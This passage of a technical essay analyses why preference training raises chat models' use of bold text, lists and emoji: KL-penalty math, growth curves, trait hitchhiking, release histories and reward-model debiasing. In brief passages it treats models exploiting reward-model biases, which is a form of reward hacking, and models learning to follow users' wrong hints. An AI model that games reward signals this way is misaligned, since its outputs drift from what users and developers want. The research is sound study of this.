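The term in brackets is the rise in log-odds, which equals $D/\beta$ at the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution for any number of possible answers, and summing its probabilities separately over the bold answers and the plain answers gives the same rule.

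The table applies the rule to a reward gap of 0.1 points.

| β | Rise in log-odds | Ceiling for a feature that starts at 0.37% | Ceiling for a feature that starts at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 36% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Under the strongest penalty, the common feature gains 23 percentage points and the rare one gains less than one, although the reward model rewards both equally. As the penalty weakens, the common feature approaches its maximum frequency and the rare one catches up.

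Without a KL penalty, any positive reward gap, even 0.001, makes 100% the best share. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the KL term only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when answers are either valid or invalid, a small $\beta$ can push a model towards ever fewer outputs.

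The rule needs an adjustment if rewards vary more among bold answers than among plain ones. For normally distributed rewards with variances $v_1$ (bold) and $v_0$ (plain), the rise is

$$\frac{D}{\beta} + \frac{v_1 - v_0}{2\beta^2}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and reward standard deviations of 0.2 for bold answers and 0.1 for the others, bold text would gain 1.5 in log-odds even if bold answers scored no higher on average. Training shifts the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, and more of those would be bold because the scores of bold answers vary more.

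### What changes when the reference model is replaced

When iterative DPO replaces the reference model after each round, the rises add up, provided that every round reaches its optimum and the reward gap stays the same. After $m$ rounds the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{mD}{\beta}$$

This equals the result of a single round with the penalty divided by $m$. The rows of the table therefore also describe one, two, five and ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$. Each round has a ceiling, but the only ceiling on the whole process is 100%, and that limit doesn't apply to counts per answer.

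This argument's weakest assumption is that the gap is constant. A reward model might raise an answer's score for the first few bold phrases but not change it for the twentieth.

### How long growth takes

A high ceiling matters little if training ends before the model gets near it. To find the speed, write $z$ for the log-odds of bold text, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and leave out the penalty for now. The average extra reward is $pD$. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, its slope with respect to $z$ is $Dp(1-p)$. Plain policy gradient moves $z$ up this slope at a learning rate $k$:

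$$\frac{dz}{dt} = kD\,p(1-p) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = kD\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ enters twice. A policy that rarely writes bold text is rarely rewarded for it, so the log-odds of using it change slowly. When the share of responses with bold text is very small, a given change in log-odds also changes that share very little.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a single logit, this means dividing the slope by $p(1-p)$, which removes one of the two factors:

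$$\frac{dz}{dt} = kD \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = kD\,p(1-p)$$

The log-odds now rise in a straight line, so the share follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%.

Under the natural gradient, a feature that starts at log-odds $-a$ takes time $a/(kD)$ to appear in half of answers. Under plain policy gradient, it takes $(2a + e^{a} - e^{-a})/(kD)$, and this time increases much faster as the starting share shrinks. The table gives these times as multiples of the time for lists, assuming equal reward gaps.

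| Starting share | Natural gradient | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (lists) | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.37% (bold) | 5.6 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 234 |

Real training follows neither rule exactly, because a language model decides whether to use bold text at many points in an answer, and the same weights serve every prompt, so learning on one prompt affects others. The blog post *Physics of RL*, which models how a habit of reasoning about reward might spread, suggests checking whether such habits follow S-shaped curves. A simple check for formatting would be to track the log-odds of bold text early in a run. The natural gradient is the better description if they rise in a straight line, and the plain gradient is better if they start slowly and speed up.

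Emoji are probably the feature most affected by a low start. If an SFT model used them in 0.1% of its answers, a PPO batch of 1,024 answers would contain about one example. Even if the reward model strongly favored emoji, the run could end before their use rose noticeably. If a little more supervised fine-tuning on answers with emoji raised the starting share to 1%, the time for emoji to appear in half of answers would fall by a third under the natural gradient and by about nine-tenths under the plain gradient. The emoji increase at Meta took only 120 steps, but those models already averaged 0.2 emoji per answer.

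A low start matters even more when formats compete. In a toy model by the alignment research group Geodesic, a policy chooses among three actions, and each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage (how much better it scores than the average). If two actions earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead because the policy samples it more often. Headers with number signs and headers in bold could plausibly compete this way. If a reward model scored them equally, a model that began with slightly more of one could end up using it almost exclusively.

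Chance can also decide the outcome. When Geodesic started 20 simulated runs with the two best actions equally likely, the runs ended with different mixtures of actions, and small batches with a high learning rate increased the differences. Two chat models could therefore differ in heading style even if their reward models were identical. In another simulation, a common action with a reward of 0.8 grew first but was later displaced by a rarer one with a reward of 1. Geodesic stresses that these results depend on how the toy policy is set up and may not carry over to language models.

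### Which reward gap counts?

So far $D$ has been a fixed bonus for bold text. In training, $D$ is the average difference in reward between the bold and plain answers the policy writes, whatever causes that difference.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make this precise with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The change in the feature's share is then

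$$\Delta p = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average factors for answers with and without the feature. The first equality is theirs, and the second follows because $s$ is either 0 or 1. If a small step increases $\omega$ in proportion to reward, the difference in brackets is $kD$, and the S-shaped rule returns with $D$ as the average gap. The covariance forecast that Wang and colleagues tested on headers and lists is a close relative of this equation.

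A feature can therefore grow even when the reward doesn't favor it directly. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and made the reward depend only on a hidden quality score. A trait more common among high-quality answers rose during training, and one more common among poor answers fell. A trait that none of the answers had could not change.

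They also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it ignored them. The sample question has four options, so following a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing. The Price equation accounted for the final change to within 0.033.

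When a feature grows only because it tends to accompany something the reward favours, this hitchhiking can stop far below 100%. Suppose half of a model's answers are thorough and half are brief, and it uses lists in 60% of the thorough ones and 20% of the brief ones, or 40% overall. If the reward favours only thoroughness, training moves the model towards thorough answers. Lists level off at 60%, because once all the answers are thorough, those with lists score no higher than those without.

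A similar process may explain another result from Soubki and colleagues, who tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on mathematics problems. The features that changed levelled off after about three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. They present the Price equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. Forecasting a whole run would also require knowing how the correlations shift during training.

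Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, but bold text would be an easy trait to test the framework on, since a program can count it without error-prone judgements.

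### Bold text and lists in log-odds

The five training runs that started from the same SFT model gave consistent results when measured in log-odds. The table shows the increase for each feature.

| Training run | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF PPO | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Bold text rose at least twice as much as lists in every run, including the two whose reward models had no planted preferences. The figures for bold are rough because only 3 of 805 answers used it at the start, so its rise under iterative DPO could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.7, still far more than the 1.2 for lists.

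The first round of iterative DPO contributed, by the same estimate, more than half of bold text's growth in log-odds, but only about 14% of its growth in percentage points. Most of the apparent delay in bold text's rise is the flat early part of an S-shaped curve, where an increase in log-odds adds few percentage points.

Bold text's low starting share can explain why it began to rise late, but makes its total rise harder to explain. Bold text rose from 0.37% to 26.9% in the time that lists went from 27% to 56%. If the two had the same reward gap, bold text would have reached only 1.2% under the natural gradient and 0.38% under the plain gradient.

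### Why did bold text rise so much more?

The reward model's win rates don't show this difference. In stripping tests, it scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time, but a win rate doesn't measure how much higher. Suppose one feature adds 0.2 points to the scores of 80% of answers and subtracts 0.2 from the rest, while another adds or subtracts 0.05 in the same proportions. Both have a win rate of 80%, but their average effects on the score are 0.12 and 0.03 points.

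The Bradley-Terry conversion doesn't apply to stripping tests. If it did, 83% would become a gap of 1.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the log-odds of bold text would rise by an absurd 16 in a single round.

If the gaps in a stripping test are normally distributed, the win rate gives the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation, which is 0.95 for bold text and 0.84 for lists. The natural gradient would require the average gap for bold text to be nearly four times the average for lists, which is possible if the gaps for bold text also vary about 3.3 times as much. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the gaps, but they planted twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because bold text tended to dominate when the numbers were equal. This suggests that the gaps for bold text were larger.

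DPO uses only which answer ranked first, not the scores, but the size of the bonus for a formatting feature still matters because real answers also differ in content. A large bonus for bold text puts the bolded answer first in many comparisons, while a small one changes the ranking only when the two answers would otherwise score about the same.

Another possible cause is that many prompts don't suit lists. The log-odds rule applies to each prompt separately, and averaging over prompts can hide much of the change. Suppose a model uses lists in 90% of its answers to a quarter of prompts, and in 6% of its answers to the rest, for an average of 27%. A rise of 2 in log-odds on every prompt brings those shares to 98.5% and 32%, for an average of 49%. The rise in log-odds calculated from the averages is only 0.9. Averaging hides little of the change for a feature that is rare on every prompt, because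 its share multiplies by nearly the same factor on each one.

If 44% of prompts could never get a list, a log-odds rise of 4.6 on the others would take lists from 27% to 56% overall, with no difference in reward gap needed. But 44% is too high, because Meta's own Llama 3 chat model used lists in 64.4% of its answers after best-of-n selection. If lists are possible on 65% of prompts, the rise on those prompts is 2.1, which would explain a bit over a quarter of the difference between 1.2 and 4.6.

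A model can learn to treat prompts differently. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of post-training for reasoning, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems. If a model learned to use lists for instructions and prose for short factual questions, the share of its answers with lists would level off well below 100%, however long training continued. Bold text fits nearly any answer, so it may also have benefited from the variety of tasks in training. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, a rare behavior that is rewarded on many kinds of task can become dominant if training includes enough of them, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. Whether formatting spreads this way is an open question.

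Correlation with length seems to explain little of the rise in bold text. When a feature is rare, doubling the length of answers roughly doubles the chance that one contains it, which would take bold text from 0.37% to about 0.7%. Bold text could also have spread with lists, since models often put the first words of a list item in bold. But lists only doubled, so at the original rate of bold text per list, bold text would still be below 1%. A feature that spreads only because it occurs alongside something rewarded can't become more common than it already is among the answers that training favours. So the reward must have acted on bold text fairly directly, unless more than a quarter of the answers of some favoured kind already contained it.

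### What best-of-n reveals about the gap

In a separate check using best-of-n sampling, the share of answers with bold text rose from 43% to only 51.9%, with up to 256 answers to choose from. If samples were independent, a judge that selected only for bold text would raise the share to $1 - 0.57^4$, or 89%, with just four.

A small reward gap would be enough to explain this. If the scores of answers to the same prompt follow a normal distribution, and answers with bold text score 0.13 standard deviations higher on average, the highest-scoring of 256 answers would contain bold text about 52% of the time, compared with 46% for the highest-scoring of 4.

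The samples may also be far from independent. Suppose the model always uses bold text on 40% of prompts, never on 48%, and a quarter of the time on the remaining 12%. The average is again 43%, but even a judge that picked a bold answer whenever one was available could not raise it above 52%. Counting how many prompts have both bold and plain answers among their 256 samples would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

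Best-of-n raised lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. In log-odds, lists rose by 0.31 and bold text by 0.37, a much smaller difference than we would expect if the reward gap for bold text were four times as large. This favours the explanation based on prompts. Meta's chat model already used both features often, probably on particular kinds of prompt, which would have limited the growth of both by similar amounts. In the SFT model, only lists were common enough for this to matter. However, the two experiments used different chat models, and the reward gap depends on which answers a model writes, so the gap could still have been larger for bold text during training.

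### How the penalty slows growth

Putting the KL penalty back into the natural gradient gives an equation for the whole curve:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = k\big[D - \beta(z - z_0)\big] \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad z(t) = z_0 + \frac{D}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-k\beta t}\right)$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting log-odds. Growth begins at speed $kD$ regardless of the penalty and slows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Replacing the reference model resets $z_0$ to the current value, so growth returns to full speed.

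This is the shape of the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to the number of extra formatting elements per answer. According to the equation, halving $\beta$ should double both the final level and the time needed to cover 63% of the rise, but both grew by less than that. Adding a constant 0.0026 to each penalty reproduces all three measured times to within a step, which fits their conjecture that something else in training also holds the model back. The adjusted equation fits the final levels less well. Starting from the 3.9 extra elements measured under the strongest penalty, it predicts 9.6 under the weakest, but the measured number was 7.4. An exact match would have been surprising, because the equation describes log-odds and these are counts of formatting elements.

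## How has formatting changed from one chat-model release to the next?

Companies that sell chat models rarely publish checkpoints, so the public record of their formatting consists mostly of release announcements and tests by outsiders. OpenAI, which has announced the most formatting changes, reported more emoji in January 2025 but has mostly promised less formatting since then. Counts are scarcer, and the best set covering several generations comes from Freeburg's essay test, in which the newest GPT and Claude models used far less markdown than the older ones. All of this evidence is observational, so it can show that two releases differ but not why.

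### OpenAI's announcements

Most entries below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to its models. The entry on the GPT-5.5 Instant launch comes from MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). The last two entries come from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) and *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate log for the app.

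| Date | Model | Announced change in formatting | Other changes in the same update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o | more emoji | newer training data, better image analysis |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o | fewer levels of markdown structure, fewer emoji | better coding and instruction-following |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | none, but a mention of a setting for emoji | new system prompt for a more conversational tone |
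| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | less unnecessary formatting, fewer emoji | new model, fewer follow-up questions |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | fewer bullet-heavy answers | fewer overly long answers, no more separate writing window |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | less unnecessary formatting | more focused answers, fewer factual errors |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | automatic choice between text, visuals and interactive elements | new model, which can start answering while still thinking |

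OpenAI gave no figures for any of the formatting changes. It listed the March 2025 reduction under "fuzzy" improvements and asked whether users noticed it too.

The log is also incomplete. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer it, but said it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. If users preferred that version partly for its layout, the amount of formatting could have increased without an announcement.

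Adding up the announced changes is risky because companies may leave other changes unannounced. Suppose a company announces three cuts in formatting of 20% each, and between them makes two unannounced changes that each increase it by 50%. Formatting ends up about 15% higher than it started, even though every announcement was accurate.

Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI promised less formatting when it launched the model, and 23 days later it promised fewer bullet-heavy answers. In August, it used the same model's answers to show how the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had improved. In the example, a user asks whether they can cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked, then adds that they will leave at 5:30. GPT-5.5 Instant's two answers contain nine bulleted items in about 340 words, or 26 per 1,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol's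 contain none in about 120 words. OpenAI presumably picked an example that favors the new model, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

Sol's first answer also includes a weather widget, which a markdown counter would miss. GPT-6 goes further and can place comparisons, diagrams and calculators inside an answer. A falling bullet count could therefore mean either that answers have become plainer or that their structure has moved from markdown into other parts of the interface. OpenAI does not mention bullets or emoji in its October announcement of GPT-6, so it is unclear whether the model uses more or fewer of them.

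### Counts from twelve models

Freeburg tested twelve models in February and March 2026 on the same ten essay topics, with no system prompt. This removes several differences that affect OpenAI's own comparisons, such as ChatGPT's personality settings. The markdown column combines headers, bullets, numbered lists and bold text. Em dashes are a useful comparison because people also associate them with AI writing.

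| Developer | Model | Markdown features per 1,000 words | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 6.03 | 4.16 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 |
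| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 |

Each model wrote about 10,000 words, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about 3,100 because of usage limits. GPT-4o's rate therefore amounts to roughly 54 formatting features and GPT-4.1's to roughly 63. That difference could easily be due to chance, especially since formatting tends to cluster in particular essays. The drop from about 63 features to none in GPT-5.4 is much too large to be due to chance.

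Even so, GPT-5.4 may use markdown in some essays, though none of the ten sampled contained any. If 26% of GPT-5.4's essays contained markdown, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in a sample of ten.

The drop could also come from a single change. A model that gives every essay a title and five section headings produces about six features per 1,000-word essay, close to the rates of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. If its successor stops using them in essays, the rate falls to zero, even if the successor still answers practical questions with long bulleted lists. The combined counts cannot show whether this happened.

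The two Claude models behind the drop from 6.15 to 0.96 also differ in size as well as age, since Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large models in Anthropic's range. Size can affect style even when the training procedure is similar. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote an answer, and it was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing, though the four models presumably share much of their training. The classifier used whole answers, so its accuracy does not show how much of the difference lay in the markdown.

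The name "GPT-4o" is also ambiguous, because ChatGPT used it for both the emoji-heavy version of January 2025 and the plainer version of March. OpenAI released the March version in its API under a label for the latest ChatGPT model, and planned to bring the improvements to a dated model later. Freeburg's figure for GPT-4o may not match what ChatGPT users saw in either month.

### Em dashes did not follow markdown

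Freeburg argues that em dashes and markdown come from the same tendency, which models learn from markdown-heavy web text. The OpenAI models fit this explanation in one respect, since both em dashes and markdown declined sharply between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The Claude models don't fit it, because their em dashes became slightly more common from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6 while their markdown fell by more than 80%.

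Later evidence on OpenAI's models points the same way. In *AI Tells* (2026), Gregory Druck and co-authors at Graphite, a marketing firm, compared AI writing with human writing from before ChatGPT. They found that GPT-6 Astra's em-dash rate was 88% below the human rate. Astra also used well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than humans, but its rate of describing what things are not was 12 times the human rate. Claude's score for mannered prose, meanwhile, rose by 19% after Opus 4.

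These are habits of prose rather than layout, but they matter for reading the release notes. A developer can reduce a habit that many people complain about while a less well-known one persists or grows. A decline in emoji or bullets is therefore weak evidence that bold text and headers have also declined, so each feature needs its own count.

### Differences between vendors

In early 2025, different companies' models formatted their answers differently enough that a classifier could usually identify a model from its markdown alone. Sun and colleagues repeated their markdown-only test on answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, all given the same prompts. The classifier identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o tended to format the title as a header and bold the key point of each numbered item, while Claude used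 plain numbered and bulleted lists.

How vendors rank depends on the prompts and the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses less formatting than GPT-4o in those answers, but in Freeburg's essays Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o have almost identical rates, 5.36 and 5.38.

Vendors may also influence one another. In another test, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok-2 and then used it to assign each of Grok-2's answers to one of the remaining models. It assigned 82.8% of them to GPT-4o. Grok-2 may have learned from text generated by ChatGPT, as Olmo 3 did, or xAI may have trained it on similar preferences.

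### How common are emoji in real ChatGPT messages?

The largest published figure for emoji comes from a Washington Post analysis of more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages written between June 2024 and July 2025. According to a summary in RTÉ's *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT*, 70% of the messages contained an emoji, and about a third contained the check mark ✅.

RTÉ applies the 70% to the whole sample, but that is hard to reconcile with the release notes. The sample covers the eight months up to the end of January 2025, when OpenAI announced more emoji, and the six months after. If the messages were spread evenly over the period, at least 47% of the earlier ones must have contained an emoji, even if every later message did. The January update would then have added emoji to answers that already used them often. The figure would make more sense if most of the messages came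 from 2025, or if it originally described only the latest month and that detail was left out when it was reported.

The counting method, which RTÉ does not describe, could also inflate the figure. A program that relies on Unicode's broad "Emoji" property would count every message containing a digit. The share of messages with a check mark avoids this problem because it concerns one specific symbol, and it indicates that at least a third of the messages contained an emoji.

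A third is still far above the earlier figures. Fewer than 1% of answers contained an emoji in the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analysed, which involved older models from many companies. But Arena visitors were testing anonymous models, whereas the Post's messages came from people using ChatGPT. Because the settings differ, the change over time could be much smaller than the gap between the two samples.

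### Training for a leaderboard

Leaderboards give companies a direct reason to train for the style that voters prefer. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on LMArena's leaderboard. The score belonged to what Meta called an experimental chat version, not the model that people could download. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the experimental version to optimize for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the answers, and reported that style and tone had been an important factor in the result. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

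This is closer to a controlled comparison than most pairs of releases, because the two versions had the same name and appeared in the same month. However, Meta did not publish how their training differed, and LMArena did not separate emoji or markdown from tone in its statement. The case is good evidence that a company tuned a model for voters and that the tuning affected its style, but it is unknown how much each formatting feature changed as a result.

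### How one habit reached several releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses internal data to trace a habit to its cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that answers in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion, as would happen if the log-odds of two rare habits rose equally. OpenAI also found many of the creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and explained that reusing a model's answers as training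 examples can strengthen a habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Outsiders could have detected the rise using the released models, but they could not have identified the reward behind it from those models alone.

### What else changes between releases?

Other changes in an update could also affect formatting. The January 2025 version of GPT-4o had training data up to June 2024, whereas the previous version's data ended in November 2023. The additional months of web text may have contained more emoji, some of them in text written by chat models. OpenAI also reported that the new model was particularly likely to use emoji if the user did. The announcement doesn't show how much of the increase came from newer data and how much from preference training.

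Some formatting changes need no training. OpenAI titled its January 2026 entry for GPT-5.2 "system prompt update" and pointed users to settings for warmth and emoji. If many people turn emoji down, the share of answers with emoji falls without any change to the model's weights.

Changes to the app can also affect how much formatting appears in chat messages. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a separate window for documents and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and moved its functions into the chat. Documents that would have opened in canvas, with their headers and lists, now appear in the model's answers. A count of markdown in chat messages could therefore rise after this update even if the model wrote the same documents as before.

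The rate of emoji use in real conversations can also change because the users change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model uses emoji in 60% of its replies to messages with emoji and 20% of its replies to other messages. If the share of users' messages with emoji rises from 10% to 30%, the share of replies with emoji rises from 24% to 32%.

The same model name may refer to different sets of weights. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol was available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chats, while Codex, OpenAI's coding product, kept the earlier version. With GPT-6, most paying users get a model called Sol and free users get one called Luna. The Pro reasoning option uses a third model, Astra, without the new visual elements. A statement about "GPT-6's formatting" therefore needs to specify the model, the product and the settings.

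Freeburg ran every model through its API with fixed prompts and no system prompt, which removes the effects of users, settings and the app. The models still differ in pretraining data, size, example answers and preference training, and an outsider cannot vary these one at a time.

### Is RLHF the deciding variable?

Freeburg argues that RLHF determines how often a model uses em dashes. Freeburg reasons that all twelve models learned from markdown-heavy text, but their em-dash rates range from 0 to 10.62 per 1,000 words, so training after pretraining must account for the difference. If this is right, the differences in markdown plausibly have the same explanation.

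The first premise is doubtful. Most of these companies do not publish their pretraining data, and Meta removed markdown markers from the web text for Llama 3. Meta's two models are also the only ones that used no em dashes. Different pretraining data could therefore explain part of the gap between Llama and the other models, but tuning also had an effect, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a few em dashes and the tuned version used none.

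Tuning covers more than RLHF, however. Freeburg lists other possible causes, including example answers, how models divide text into tokens, and default system prompts. Sun and colleagues showed that example answers alone can give two copies of one base model clearly different styles.

Freeburg also points out that the explanation is hard to test because it fits any result. It can claim that fine-tuning amplified the tendency in models that use many em dashes and suppressed it in models that use few. Comparing two versions of a model that differ only in their preference training would give better evidence, but no company has released such a pair for a leading commercial model.

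Even that comparison could miss part of the effect of preference training, because a reward used for one release may shape the example answers for the next, as the goblin case suggests. A researcher would then need the training records of both releases to find the original cause.

Freeburg's evidence supports only the narrower claim that companies' choices after pretraining strongly affect the style of their models. It does not show that preference training matters more than the other choices, for em dashes or for markdown. OpenAI's announcements don't isolate the effect of preference training either. It may well have caused both the increase in emoji in January 2025 and the later reductions, but new data or new example answers could have caused the same changes.

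## What slows or reverses the growth of formatting?

Developers can limit formatting at every stage, from the preference data to the instructions that accompany a conversation. Many published corrections target the reward model, and researchers usually judge them by how the corrected model scores pairs of answers. That test is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues trained a chat model with a reward model that had almost no measurable preference for lists, and the chat model still produced more lists. A better test is to train a chat model with the corrected reward model and count the formatting in its answers.

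### Deleting formatted examples

The simplest remedy is to delete every preference pair in which either answer contains bold text or a list. When Zhang and colleagues did this, they lost 57% of their pairs. The resulting reward model had no detectable preference for either format in stripping tests, choosing the bold version 49% of the time and the list version 52.5%. But it was worse at judging content, with 64.4% accuracy on Chat-Hard, the harder of RewardBench's two chat categories, against 71.4% for a reward model trained on all the pairs. The researchers blame the smaller dataset, but the formatted answers may also have been unusually informative. Deleting a random 57% of pairs instead would test whether dataset size explains the drop.

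The more common a feature is, the more data deletion removes. By the UltraFeedback figures given earlier, deleting pairs with bold text alone would remove at most 6% of the data, while deleting pairs with lists would remove 35% to 62%. Deletion is therefore practical for bold text or emoji, but much less so for lists.

### Separate scores for quality and formatting

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and training a reward model with two outputs, one score for quality, $r_Q$, and one for a formatting feature, $r_F$. The ranking loss applies Bradley-Terry to their sum, so the two scores together must explain which answer won:

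$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_F(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_F(x,y_l)\big)$$

A second loss determines which score accounts for the formatting. If $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = |\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_F, n)$$

Lowering this loss pushes the correlation between quality and formatting towards zero and makes the feature score follow the formatting count. A coefficient sets the weight of this loss relative to the ranking loss. After training, the developer discards the feature score and uses only the quality score. The paper says it evaluates the model with the feature score, but this looks like a mistake, because that score would strongly favour formatted answers.

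The correlation is hard to estimate when a feature is rare. In a batch of 128 preferred answers, about four would contain bold text, so the correlation would depend mostly on those four. If no answer contained bold text, the correlation would be undefined. Zhang and colleagues therefore reordered the data to group pairs containing the feature, and skipped the correlation loss for batches without it.

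The first two result columns below give win rates in stripping tests, where 50% means no preference. The other columns give accuracy on RewardBench after the researchers removed pairs where a preference for formatting could determine the choice.

| Correction | Bold | Lists | Reasoning | Safety | Chat-Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 98.3 |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0 | 52.5 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 92.2 |
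| Two scores for bold, original order | 56.0 | not reported | 81.0 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| Two scores for bold, reordered | 54.5 | not reported | 88.6 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 98.0 |
| Two scores for lists, reordered | not reported | 54.0 | 89.4 | 83.6 | 72.9 | 98.4 |
| Two scores for both, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 72.8 | 97.2 |

The method removed nearly all of the measured preference with almost no loss of accuracy when it included reordering. Without reordering, correcting for bold text did about as much damage as deleting most of the data.

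Zhang and colleagues then used the corrected reward model to rank eight existing chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. The team did not train a chat model with the corrected reward model, so its effect on formatting during training is unknown.

Correlation can also miss a nonlinear relationship between formatting and score. If a reward model scored answers with about five bullets above those with none or ten, the correlation between score and number of bullets could be zero even though the number of bullets affected the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) addresses this with a method called DIR. A small classifier uses the reward model's internal representations of two answers to predict how their formatting differs. The reward model trains on preferences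 as usual, but with an added penalty when those representations help the classifier predict correctly.

DIR brought the win rates to 51.2% for bold text and 52% for lists. Its Chat-Hard accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 72.8% for the two-score method, although its Chat accuracy was lower, at 93%. Part of DIR's lead may come from its newer base model. Its reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B, while the figures for the older methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, whose reward models started from Llama 3 8B.

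### Editing a finished reward model

Other methods change a reward model without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers that differed only in markdown. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markdown, and set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the leading candidate features were in the second to fourth layers, where models tend to process surface details of text.

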